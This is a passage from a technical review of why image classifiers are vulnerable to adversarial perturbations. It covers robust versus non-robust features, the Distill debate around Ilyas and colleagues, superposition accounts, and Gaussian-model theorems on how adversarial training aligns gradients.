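against an attacker with a budget of at least $2\eta$, where $p$ is the reliability of $x_1$. With $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19, so 99% accuracy on clean data allows at most 19% under attack, and 96% allows at most 76%.

This happens because an attacked example looks just like a rare natural one. After the attack, the weak numbers indicate the wrong label, while $x_1$ usually still matches the correct label. The same disagreement occurs in the 5% of clean examples where $x_1$ is wrong, and there the weak numbers indicate the correct label. A classifier that gets those examples right will also rely on the weak numbers under attack, when the disagreement occurs in 95% of cases and the weak numbers are wrong. More training data doesn't help, because the limit follows from the data distribution.

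They also proved, for one kind of linear classifier and a slightly larger $\eta$, that standard training gives over 99% accuracy on clean data but less than 1% under attack. For any budget below 1, adversarial training gives 95% on both, the same as using $x_1$ alone.

The toy model reproduces two of the findings from images. The best perturbation against the averaging classifier spreads over 10,000 numbers that individually mean almost nothing. To fool the robust classifier, the attacker has to change the one number that carries a clear meaning, which takes about 17 times the perturbation budget. But Tsipras and colleagues built the strong feature into the model by hand. Only experiments can show whether photographs contain weak and strong signals of this kind, and whether the strong ones are what people see.

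They partly tested the toy model on MNIST. A linear classifier with standard training became robust when they let it use only the pixels that correlated relatively well with the label. Adding pixels with weaker correlations raised its accuracy and lowered its robustness, as the toy model predicts. They also warned that some weak correlations in a limited training set arise by chance and wouldn't help on new images.

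### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues turned the two kinds of signal into definitions. A feature is any function $f$ that takes an image and returns a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is $\rho$-useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0.$$

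It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst perturbation in the allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even for $\gamma = 0$, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong label on average. For the toy model with a budget of 0.06, the definitions give these values.

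| Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| One weak number | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average of the weak numbers | 0.95 | −0.95 |

Standard training rewards usefulness regardless of the last column, so it does not favor $x_1$ over the average. Ilyas and colleagues describe image classifiers the same way. A tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts equally well.

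### Training sets with only one kind of feature

Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to build new versions of CIFAR-10 in which only one kind of feature, robust or non-robust, should predict the label.

The first version was meant to keep only robust features. They adversarially trained a network with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For each training image $x$, they picked another training image at random, altered it over 1,000 steps to bring the robust network's representation of it close to that of $x$, and gave the result the label of $x$. Engstrom and colleagues used much the same search to match single images, and the results look like $x$ for the same reason. Any feature that the robust network ignores stays as it was in the random starting image, so it shouldn't predict the label.

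They then trained a new network on these images without any attacks and tested it on ordinary photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network doing the matching. The entries are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly.

| Training | Unaltered images | Attack at 0.25 | Attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
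| Adversarial, on original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Standard, on images matched through the robust network | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Standard, on images matched through a standard network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The third row matters most because standard training produced a partly robust network once the images had changed. Stronger attacks of up to 2,500 steps lowered its accuracy at 0.25 by no more than two points, and networks of a different design gave similar results. So vulnerability depends at least partly on the data. But the new network is far less robust than the one used to make its training images. Some of this gap comes from the difference between matched images and real photographs, since the new network withstood attacks on 62.5% of new matched images.

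The other two versions were meant to keep only non-robust features, and their images look mislabelled. For every training image, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class, ran targeted PGD against a standard network for 100 steps with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and labelled the altered image with the target. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that budget changes each pixel value by about 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 255. In one version, they drew the target at random from all classes, including the true one. In the other, they shifted every class one place along the list, so cats were labelled "deer" and deer were labelled "dog".

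In both versions, the visible object matches its label only by chance, if at all. A new network trained on either version still classified unaltered photographs correctly much more often than expected by chance.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed towards the next class in the list | 43.7 | 64.4 |

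Chance on CIFAR-10 is 10%. The last row is the more surprising because the visible content of those images perfectly predicts the wrong label they were assigned. A network that had learned from the visible cats would label every new cat a deer. The trained network gave this shifted answer for 16.2% of test images and the true answer for 43.7%. It had learned to recognize deer mostly from faint traces of "deer" in pictures of cats. If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the first network, training on them would not have helped the second network recognize real deer.

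### From brittle features to visible perturbations

These results suggest why perturbations against robust models show features of the target class. An attack changes whichever features alter the model's answer with the smallest perturbation. In a standard model, these are non-robust features, and the result looks like noise. Adversarial training raises the loss of any model that depends on features an attacker can reverse within the perturbation budget, so the model has to rely on others. An attack must then change those other features, which adds visible parts of the target class. Ilyas and colleagues also proved a version of this for data drawn from two normal distributions.

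The argument works only if the remaining features are visible, which doesn't follow from the definition. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as brittle and "(thus)" incomprehensible to humans, but their formula specifies a set of allowed perturbations and doesn't mention human perception. Suppose that photographs of one class had a slight blue tint that raised the blue value of every pixel by 20 steps out of 255. That is an ℓ2 change of 2.5 on a CIFAR-10 image, five times the budget, so an attacker could not remove the tint. It would be a robust feature, but most people would ignore it. The classifier that linked horses with blue sky had learned a similar feature.

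The argument also depends on adversarial training removing the brittle features, and the evidence for this is better. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to make the perturbations for the shifted labels, the new network gave the true label for only 5.8% of test images and the shifted label for 65.5%. It had learned from the visible objects, because the perturbations contained nothing more predictive. This result is partly trivial, since perturbations within the budget usually fail to change a robust network's answer. Still, if the robust network had kept strong brittle features, the attack would have used them.

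### Perturbations that teach nothing

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper, most of them with new experiments. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) tried to build perturbations with no useful features. He pointed out that an ordinary attack might add features of the target class almost by accident. For example, altering a picture of a dog so that a model classifies it as an aeroplane could make the picture bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky.

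To avoid this, he trained ten further networks $f_i$ of the same design as the network $f$ under attack, and at each step moved the image in the direction

$$-\Big(\nabla_x L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[\nabla_x L(f_i, x, y)\big]\Big).$$

The first term pushes $f$ towards the target class $t$, while the second keeps the other ten networks on the true class $y$. A pattern that all the networks classify as "aeroplane" would raise the second term, so the attack has to search for a pattern that only $f$ responds to.

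With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attack fooled $f$ on 98.6% of images, almost as often as ordinary PGD. But a freshly trained network classified only 0.8% of the perturbed images as the target class, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels.

| Perturbations in the training set | True answer | Shifted answer |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 2.5 | 75.9 |
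| PGD, ℓ2 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

Networks trained on his perturbations learned only to give the visible objects the wrong labels. So a standard network has weaknesses that carry no information about the classes, and these "bugs" are as easy to find as the features. His PGD results also qualify the original finding. With ℓ∞ perturbations, the new network learned more from the visible objects than from the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues had found the reverse with an ℓ2 budget a fifth the size of his. The preference for hidden patterns evidently varies with the set-up.

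Nakkiran also showed that bugs can arise when the data contains no brittle feature. His images were either all black (−1) or all white (+1), with a little noise in each pixel, and one label in ten was wrong. A simple linear rule tells the two apart and withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when he trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after a single pass through the data, but memorising the wrong labels then bent its decision boundary towards the ordinary images.

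Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They agreed that adversarial examples can be bugs and said they had never meant to deny it. They wanted to show that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because some vulnerability comes from patterns that help models classify new images. They also said they were not claiming that the dataset alone is responsible, since some architectures might not learn its brittle features. Nakkiran's experiments don't contradict this narrower position.

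His result partly explains the noise that adversarial training removes. A standard model's gradient contains both patterns that many networks learn and quirks specific to that network. Adversarial training has to suppress both, because PGD will use either. The absence of noise in a robust model's gradient therefore isn't evidence that all of the noise in a standard model's gradient was predictive.

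### Visible features hidden in the noise

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the networks trained on mislabelled images had learned from non-robust features. A perturbation can't reverse a robust feature, but it can shift one slightly. Suppose a feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1 toward the assigned label. Among images labelled "dog" at random, half are cats at 0.9 and half are dogs at −1.1, so the average is −0.1. For images labelled "cat", it is +0.1. A network can learn this slight difference and then use the feature to classify new photographs, where it is at full strength.

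To measure this leakage, Goh trained a linear model on only ten features, taken from a provably robust linear classifier. Trained on the set with random targets, the model reached 23.5% accuracy on real photographs, well above the 10% expected by chance. This is a lower limit, because nonlinear features might reveal more leakage. Trained on the set with shifted labels, it reached only 6.8%. There the nudge is too small to matter. A cat labelled "dog" still has a feature value of 0.9, so the model learns to associate a cat's features with the label "dog".

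This objection therefore does not affect the 43.7% figure, but 63.3% overstates how much a network can learn from non-robust features alone. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had designed the shifted labels partly to rule out leakage. One of their own results also fits Goh's account. A new network trained on images that a robust network had perturbed towards random classes reached 25.2% accuracy on real photographs, even though such perturbations should contain hardly any non-robust features.

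The leakage might also help explain the visible patterns that Jalwana and colleagues drew out of a standard network. If each noisy perturbation contains a trace of robust features, optimising one perturbation over many images could strengthen the trace until people can see it. Goh's experiment shows that a perturbation can look like noise and still contain some robust content, but it doesn't directly show this effect, because his ten features are crude linear templates.

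### Doubts about the definition

Goh and Nakkiran both thought the definition of a non-robust feature was too loose. Nakkiran called it vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. For example, a function could equal the robust feature on every natural image but have the opposite sign right next to each one. Every dataset has non-robust features in this sense, so one can't learn anything about the data from their existence.

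In a second comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh looked at linear features, for which he could separate the two parts of robust usefulness:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

Here $a$ is the list of weights, $\|a\|_*$ measures how far an attacker can move the weighted sum per unit of budget, and $\|a\|_\Sigma$ measures how much the sum varies naturally. Goh applied this to trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10, using the main directions along which the pictures vary. Fine-grained directions were less robust than coarse ones but also less useful, and no single direction was both clearly useful and non-robust. He obtained a useful, non-robust feature by adding many weak directions, as in the toy model.

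Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can also produce a feature that meets the definition of useful and non-robust. In the toy model, one such feature is $x_1$ plus 0.02 times each of 1,000 pure-noise numbers with variance 1. Its usefulness is 0.76, and an attack with a budget of 0.06 lowers this to −0.30. It therefore counts as useful and non-robust, although only the robust $x_1$ makes it useful and an attacker exploits only the noise.

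Such mixtures would undercut the explanation, since a standard model might then use the same features as a robust one, with fragile noise attached. But the shifted labels are evidence against this as a full account. An attack on a mixture would change only the useless part, so a new network would link the visible part with the wrong label and fail on real photographs. Networks did this with Nakkiran's perturbations but not with those of Ilyas and colleagues. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition can capture, as both sides agreed.

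### Are the hidden features in the data or in the training method?

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) also questioned the experiment. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes, until it classified about 63% of images correctly, and used it to relabel the whole training set. He then discarded every image it had labelled correctly, which left 18,768 unaltered photographs with wrong labels. A new network trained only on these mislabelled photographs reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. In a similar experiment, a digit classifier was used to label pictures of clothes as digits, and a new network trained on those pictures and labels classified real digits with 91.0% accuracy.

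Wallace concluded that this kind of learning doesn't require the perturbations. The first network's labels carry information about what it has learned, and the second network recovers that information by training on them, which is called distillation. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this restated their own hypothesis, since the second network can recover useful features only if the first had them. For example, if the first network labels a horse on grass as a frog, it has learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs, and the second network learns the same association from the wrong label.

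Both descriptions fit most of the results, but Nakkiran's perturbations are evidence that distillation isn't a complete explanation. The labels on his images also matched the first network's answers, yet the second network recovered almost nothing. Wallace's experiment does show that a network can learn from apparently nonsensical data without an invisible signal, because a green background is visible.

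*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) weakens the idea that non-robust features belong to the data. Li and colleagues tested these features under self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels, for instance by filling in hidden patches. Non-robust features had helped networks trained with labels but were of little use here, while robust and natural features were useful in both settings. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts that work for one training method. They also found that self-supervised networks trained on robust features were still largely non-robust. The partial robustness that Ilyas and colleagues got from altered images may therefore depend on training with labels, and restricting a model to robust features may not be enough to make it robust.

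### Superposition

The accounts above concern which patterns a model has learned, while a more recent proposal concerns how the model stores them. A network layer describes an image with a fixed number of values, $n$, and researchers often treat each learned feature as a direction in that $n$-dimensional space. Only $n$ directions can be at right angles to one another, but the network can store more than $n$ features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Each active feature then slightly activates those it overlaps with. This usually does little harm because most features are absent from any one image, but an attacker can faintly activate many features at once, in whatever combination most increases the target's activation.

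Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out the best perturbation for a simple case. The network receives evidence for each of several classes, compresses it into fewer dimensions, and has to name the class with the most evidence. If $w_i$ is the direction that stores class $i$, the most efficient ℓ2 perturbation from class $j$ to class $k$ changes the evidence for each class $i$ in proportion to

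$$w_i \cdot (w_k - w_j).$$

Suppose a network represents seven classes, A to G, as arrows of length 1 spaced evenly around a circle in two dimensions. An attack that changes the class from B to F lowers the evidence for B by 1.90 units and raises the evidence for F by the same amount. It also lowers the evidence for A by 0.85 and C by 1.52, and raises it for E by 1.52 and G by 0.85. The other classes account for 46% of the total squared change in evidence. If the network had seven dimensions and kept the arrows at right angles, the attack would change the evidence only for B and F.

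The perturbations that PGD found closely matched this formula. With 6 classes in 2 dimensions, their cosine similarity to the predicted perturbation was 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random perturbations score 0. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, it was 0.92. Attacks transferred between networks in 5% of cases when the networks arranged their features differently, and in up to 98% when the arrangements were alike. Stevinson and colleagues then found the predicted structure in image classifiers with a narrow layer before the class scores. They consider superposition sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and think it adds to the explanations based on data.

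Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition could be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 values and reconstruct them. Such networks store more features in superposition when each feature is rarer, so the researchers varied superposition by changing how rare the features were. Across 30 networks, vulnerability generally rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

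They then reversed the experiment and trained the networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. The networks became more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the standard network as in the robust one. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

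The evidence from real image models is less direct because nobody can yet control how much superposition they have. Gorton and Lewis used four versions of ResNet-18, one standard and three trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. On each version, they trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's values from a few entries in a much larger learned dictionary. With the same number of entries, the autoencoders rebuilt the more robust models' values more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other cause, but a robust model's values would also be easier to rebuild if they varied in fewer ways from image to image.

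Another measurement fits the theory better. In the network's last stage, a clean image activated about 126 dictionary entries on average, and a PGD image about 351. An attack that works by faintly activating many unrelated features should have this effect. Single-step attacks, which are weaker, activated only 128.

The theory offers an after-the-fact explanation of what researchers had seen in robust models. When features overlap less, an attacker gains little by activating unrelated features and has to activate those of the target class, so the perturbation should show the target. Individual parts of the network should also be easier to interpret, and accuracy should fall because the network can store fewer features. Gorton and Lewis did not measure what perturbations look like in any of their experiments.

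The link between robustness and superposition also seems less regular than they suggest. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) measured superposition by estimating how many dimensions a layer would need to hold its features without interference. Adversarial training reduced superposition when the task was hard for the network's size, but let the network expand its features on simple tasks. If perturbations also show the target's features on simple tasks, reduced superposition can't be the general explanation.

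Ilyas and colleagues think a noisy perturbation against a standard model is made of brittle patterns that predict the label. On the superposition account, it could instead be made of faint amounts of ordinary features, such as fur, wheels or leaves, that happen to overlap with the target in how the network stores them. A standard model might then rely mostly on features people would recognise and still produce noise under attack. For a second network to learn from such perturbations, it would have to store its features with similar overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues think that networks trained on similar data do, because correlations in the data shape how the features are arranged.

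### Three claims about a robust model

People often conflate three claims when they take the visible perturbations to show that robust models see as humans do. Some of these claims have much stronger evidence than others.

The first claim is that the model uses visible features. The perturbations are good evidence for this, because adding the features changes the model's answer. The altered training sets also support it, since images that preserve what a robust network represents look like the right class to people and are enough to train a new classifier to 85.4% accuracy. Networks with standard training use visible features too. When trained on images with shifted labels and a robust network's perturbations, they learned mainly from the visible objects.

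The same experiments count against the much stronger claim that the model uses only visible features. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Ilyas and colleagues classified 90.8% of clean images correctly, and 70.9% under attack at its training budget. On about a fifth of all test images, a change of about two steps per pixel value still overturned a correct answer, and a change that small can hardly add a new object. Whether the cause is leftover brittle features, bugs or overlapping storage, the model responds to something that people don't see. A perturbation also shows only what the attack changed, so a feature that the model uses but that is harder to change may never appear in it.

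This work gives the least support to the third claim, that the model uses visible features as people do. In the toy model, adversarial training selects $x_1$ only because an attacker can't reverse it with a small perturbation. A feature can meet that condition and still play a different part in the model's decisions than in a person's. For example, a model may use the background to identify an animal. Ilyas and colleagues expected that making models both robust and interpretable would require building human assumptions explicitly into their training.

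In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner accepts that features invisible to people help to predict labels, but argues that this doesn't settle what those features are. Some could be real properties of objects that people can't perceive, and others could be artefacts of the way networks process images. Artefacts can still be useful for prediction, as a lens flare in a photograph can be. His argument also applies to visible features, because a person can recognise a pattern in a perturbation without knowing what the model uses it as evidence for.

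## The first mathematical explanations, 2019

Perturbations against robust models are large enough to see because small ones rarely change the model's answer. Their size doesn't explain why they resemble the target class, since Kaur and colleagues got only grainy images from a standard network with the same ℓ2 budget of 40. An explanation also has to account for the direction of the perturbation.

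Perturbations in most directions show no visible features of the target concept. On a photograph with 150,528 pixel values, a perturbation of length 40 in a random direction moves the image by only about 40/√150,528 ≈ 0.1 along any direction fixed in advance, such as one that would make a dog look more like a bird. In 2019, two groups worked out what the gradient of a simple classifier aligns with. Ilyas and colleagues compared the gradient with the difference between the classes. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues compared it with the image itself in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*.

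### Two classes with normal distributions

In the model of Ilyas and colleagues, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the image $x$ comes from a multivariate normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The average images of the two classes are $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and $\Sigma$ describes how images vary within a class. They analyze the model in coordinates that vary independently, so $\Sigma$ reduces to a list of variances, one per coordinate.

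Training picks the mean and covariance that make the training data most probable, which is called maximum likelihood. The classifier then returns the label under which $x$ is more probable. This label is the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, a linear score, so the input gradient points the same way for every image:

$$\nabla_x f \;\propto\; \Sigma^{-1}\mu.$$

Each entry of the gradient is the class mean divided by the variance, so a coordinate where the classes barely differ can still have a large entry if it varies little within each class.

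Suppose $\mu = (1, 0.2)$ and the variances are 1 and 0.01. The gradient is (1/1, 0.2/0.01) = (1, 20), which is about 76 degrees from (1, 0.2), the direction between the class means. An attacker who follows the gradient changes almost only the second coordinate, although the class means differ five times as much in the first.

In an image, these coordinates would be patterns spread over many pixels. The first could be a coarse pattern, such as a large dark shape, that differs a lot between the classes but also varies a lot within each class. This pattern alone predicts the label with 84.1% accuracy. The second could be a faint, fine-grained pattern that is nearly constant within a class. It predicts the label with 97.7% accuracy, but a change of 0.2 cancels the average difference it shows. This second pattern is a non-robust feature and, like the one Goh built for trucks and frogs, is best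 understood as a sum of many faint patterns.

The first theorem of Ilyas and colleagues says when a standard classifier of this kind is most vulnerable. The attacker pays a price $C$ for larger perturbations instead of having a fixed budget, and with $d$ coordinates the extra loss it causes is

$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I + (C\,\Sigma - I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big] - d,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for a variance of 1 in every direction, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. For a fixed total variance, the extra loss is smallest when all the variances are equal. With $C = 200$, the variances 1 and 0.01 give an extra loss of 3.01, while two variances of 0.505 give 0.04. An ℓ2 budget treats all directions alike, but the classifier measures each change relative to the natural variation in that direction. The attacker exploits the mismatch.

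### Robust training evens out the variances

In the robust version of the problem, an attacker moves each training image by up to $\varepsilon$ in ℓ2 length to make it as improbable as possible for its class. The learner picks the mean and covariance that fit best after the attack. According to the second theorem, it still learns the true mean, but replaces the true covariance with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}.$$

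Without an attacker, $1/\lambda$ is zero and the formula returns $\Sigma$. As the budget grows, $\lambda$ falls and the term $\frac{1}{\lambda}I$ adds more variance, equally in every direction. This makes little difference to a coordinate that already varies a lot, but a large difference to one that barely varies, whose weight falls sharply.

The two-coordinate example uses $\lambda = 2$, chosen only for illustration. The learned variances become 0.5 + 0.5 + √0.75 = 1.87 and 0.005 + 0.5 + √0.005025 = 0.58, so their ratio drops from 100 to about 3. The table compares the resulting classifier with the standard one.

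| | Standard | Robust, $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 20) | (0.54, 0.35) |
| Angle to the line between the means | 76° | 22° |
| Distance from a class mean to the decision boundary | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy on unaltered data | 98.7% | 87.0% |
| Accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of 0.25 | 49.9% | 79.7% |

For an image at the class mean (1, 0.2), the shortest perturbation that reaches the standard classifier's boundary lowers the first coordinate by 0.01 and the second by 0.25. For the robust classifier, the shortest perturbation lowers them by 0.80 and 0.52. This moves the coarse pattern most of the way to the midpoint between the classes, so a person who sees only that pattern would notice a change towards the other class. Even if the standard perturbation were stretched to 0.95, the length of the robust one, it would lower the first coordinate by only 0.05.

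The robust classifier is less accurate on unaltered data because it gives up most of the more reliable signal. Robustness does not always reduce accuracy, however. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a dataset for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training finds a fragile one.

The second theorem covers only budgets below an unspecified threshold and a slightly simplified attacker, which applies one linear rule to all images and has to meet the size limit only on average. The difference from the original problem disappears as the number of dimensions grows, so it should matter little for photographs. But the two-coordinate example illustrates the formula and doesn't exactly solve the original problem.

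The third theorem concerns the gradients. If $f$ is the standard classifier and $f_r$ the robust one, then

$$\min_{\mu}\frac{\langle \mu, \nabla_x f_r\rangle}{\|\mu\|\,\|\nabla_x f_r\|} \;>\; \min_{\mu}\frac{\langle \mu, \nabla_x f\rangle}{\|\mu\|\,\|\nabla_x f\|}.$$

Each fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the line between the class means, so a larger value means better alignment. The minimum over all class means is the worst possible alignment. It equals $2\sqrt{\kappa}/(1+\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance. In the example, the largest possible angle is 79 degrees for the standard classifier and 32 degrees for the robust one.

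This result concerns worst cases and doesn't guarantee an improvement for every pair of classes. For instance, if the classes differ only in the first coordinate, both gradients already lie on the line between the means. With two coordinates, though, the angle can never increase, because the formula for $\Sigma_r$ only brings the variances closer together.

### Attackers who want a wrong label

The attacker in this model has an odd aim. Making an image improbable for its own class can mean pushing it away from the other class, whereas a real attack tries to cause a wrong label. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) solves that version for the same two classes. The best possible classifier is linear, so even a deep network could not do better on this data. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*,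 simplified the result to

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu - z).$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, and $z$ is the perturbation within the budget that most reduces the difference between the classes, relative to their natural variation. In effect, the attacker shifts each class towards the other by $z$, and the best defence is the standard classifier for the shifted classes.

For an ℓ2 budget smaller than the length of $\mu$, this becomes $w \propto (\Sigma + cI)^{-1}\mu$, where $c$ grows with the budget. This is again a blend of the covariance with the identity matrix, so the main conclusion of Ilyas and colleagues doesn't depend on maximum likelihood or on their attacker's unusual objective. In the example, the gradient of the best classifier is 73 degrees from the line between the means at a budget of 0.1, 38 degrees at 0.25 and 12 degrees at 0.5.

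An ℓ∞ budget has a different effect. When every coordinate has the same variance, *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) shows that the best linear classifier moves each entry of $\mu$ towards zero by $\varepsilon$ and sets every entry smaller than $\varepsilon$ to zero. For the example with unequal variances, treating each coordinate as one pixel, the formula of Dan and colleagues gives a gradient of (0.9, 10) at a budget of 0.1 and (0.8, 0) at 0.2. The second coordinate dominates until the budget gets close to that coordinate's class mean, and then its gradient falls to zero. This resembles the linear MNIST classifier of Tsipras and colleagues, which kept only the strongly correlated pixels after adversarial training.

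The type of budget therefore determines which features survive. Dan and colleagues compare two problems with 10,000 pixels, each with variance 1. In the first, the class mean is 0.06 in every pixel. In the second, it is 6 in a single pixel and 0 elsewhere. The two problems are as easy as each other, both without an attacker and under any given ℓ2 budget. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 reduces accuracy on the first to chance but barely affects the second. The theorems on covariance are about ℓ2 attackers, but robust models also show visible features after ℓ∞ training, so blending the covariance with the identity matrix can't be the whole mechanism.

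### Distance to the boundary and resemblance to the image

Etmann and colleagues started from the gradient maps of robust models, which show the outlines of the object in the photograph. Consider a linear classifier that returns the sign of $w \cdot x$. The distance from an image to the decision boundary is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta|,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient $w$. They call the middle expression the alignment of image and gradient. For this classifier, robustness and alignment are the same quantity. If an image has length 100 and lies 1 away from the boundary, its gradient is at 89.4 degrees to it, almost a right angle. If it lies 50 away, the angle is 60 degrees.

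Many deep networks are piecewise linear, so a similar relation holds for them. Without bias terms, the constants that a network adds at each layer, doubling every pixel value would double every score, and the equality would survive if one estimates the distance from the local gradient. Biases turn it into an upper bound:

$$\tilde\rho(x) \le \frac{|x \cdot g|}{\|g\|} + \frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|}.$$

Here $\tilde\rho$ is the estimated distance, $g$ is the gradient of the score difference between the predicted class and its nearest rival, and $\beta$ is the part of that difference due to the biases. If $\beta$ is small, an image can't be far from the boundary unless it is well aligned with $g$. The bound is loose when $\beta$ is large.

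To test the relation, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at seven settings. They varied robustness by changing the strength of a penalty on the length of the loss gradient, much like the one Ross and Doshi-Velez had used. They measured robustness with three attacks, using 1,000 adversarial examples per network.

The relation held for averages. On ImageNet, median alignment rose steadily with median robustness. On MNIST it also rose, but levelled off once the median distance to the boundary reached about 2.4. Around that point, the biases began to account for much more of the score difference, so the network behaved less like the linear model.

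In an MNIST network, the images furthest from the decision boundary were also the best aligned with their gradients, but individual ImageNet photographs showed no visible correlation between distance and alignment. Etmann and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinearity of any accurate ImageNet model, not to errors in the estimated distance, which closely tracked the distance that a strong attack found on both datasets. On ImageNet, the product of image and gradient had a median of about zero before they took its absolute value, so the gradient was slightly opposed to the image in roughly half of cases. The rise in median alignment therefore reflects a wider spread in both directions, which is weaker support than a growing resemblance to the photograph would have been.

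As the ImageNet networks became more robust, the linear part of the bound rose from under 55% of the total to almost 85%. Etmann and colleagues conjecture that the penalty made these networks more linear. If so, alignment rose partly because the networks were more robust and partly because the linear argument fitted them better. Etmann and colleagues tested no other way of making networks robust, so their measurements don't show that adversarial training works the same way.

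They also warn against equating alignment with interpretability. The black background pixels of an MNIST digit have a value of zero and add nothing to the product, so a gradient that marks where a stroke must be absent does not increase the alignment. Shifting or rescaling the pixel values also changes the alignment. Alignment concerns only the image already present, so it is more relevant to gradient maps than to perturbations.

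Etmann and colleagues suggested that training for alignment might make a network robust, though their penalty would also shorten the gradient, which could produce robustness by itself. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) later reported that classifiers trained with an objective that directly promotes perceptually aligned gradients became significantly more robust on several datasets and architectures. This makes it less likely that the alignment is a by-product of one training method, but it doesn't explain why robust training produces it.

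### From class means to visible features

The Gaussian model comes closer to explaining the perturbations because it predicts which way the gradient turns. But it equates the visible difference between two classes with the difference between their average images, which is a poor match for photographs. Dogs appear in many poses, places and colours, so the average of thousands of dog photographs is a blur, and subtracting the average bird photograph leaves another blur. Following a gradient that pointed exactly along this difference would add smooth patches of colour, but no beaks or feathers.

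Santurkar and colleagues drew blurry starting images from a normal distribution fitted to each class. Recognisable objects appeared only after they adjusted these images along the robust network's gradient, so the network must have learned visible structure that a normal distribution leaves out.

A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so an attack would add the same pattern to every photograph. The gradient of a deep network changes with the image. A theory of what an attack adds to a particular photograph therefore has to specify which changes would make that photograph look like a natural image of another class. Later explanations use the data manifold for this, although *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) still described the underlying mechanisms as unclear.

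## Explanations from the shape of the data, 2020 to 2026

A gradient can show which features a classifier uses only if it depends on how the classifier reaches its answers. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that it may not. The final step of most classifiers, the softmax, turns the class scores $f_1(x), f_2(x), \dots$ into probabilities:

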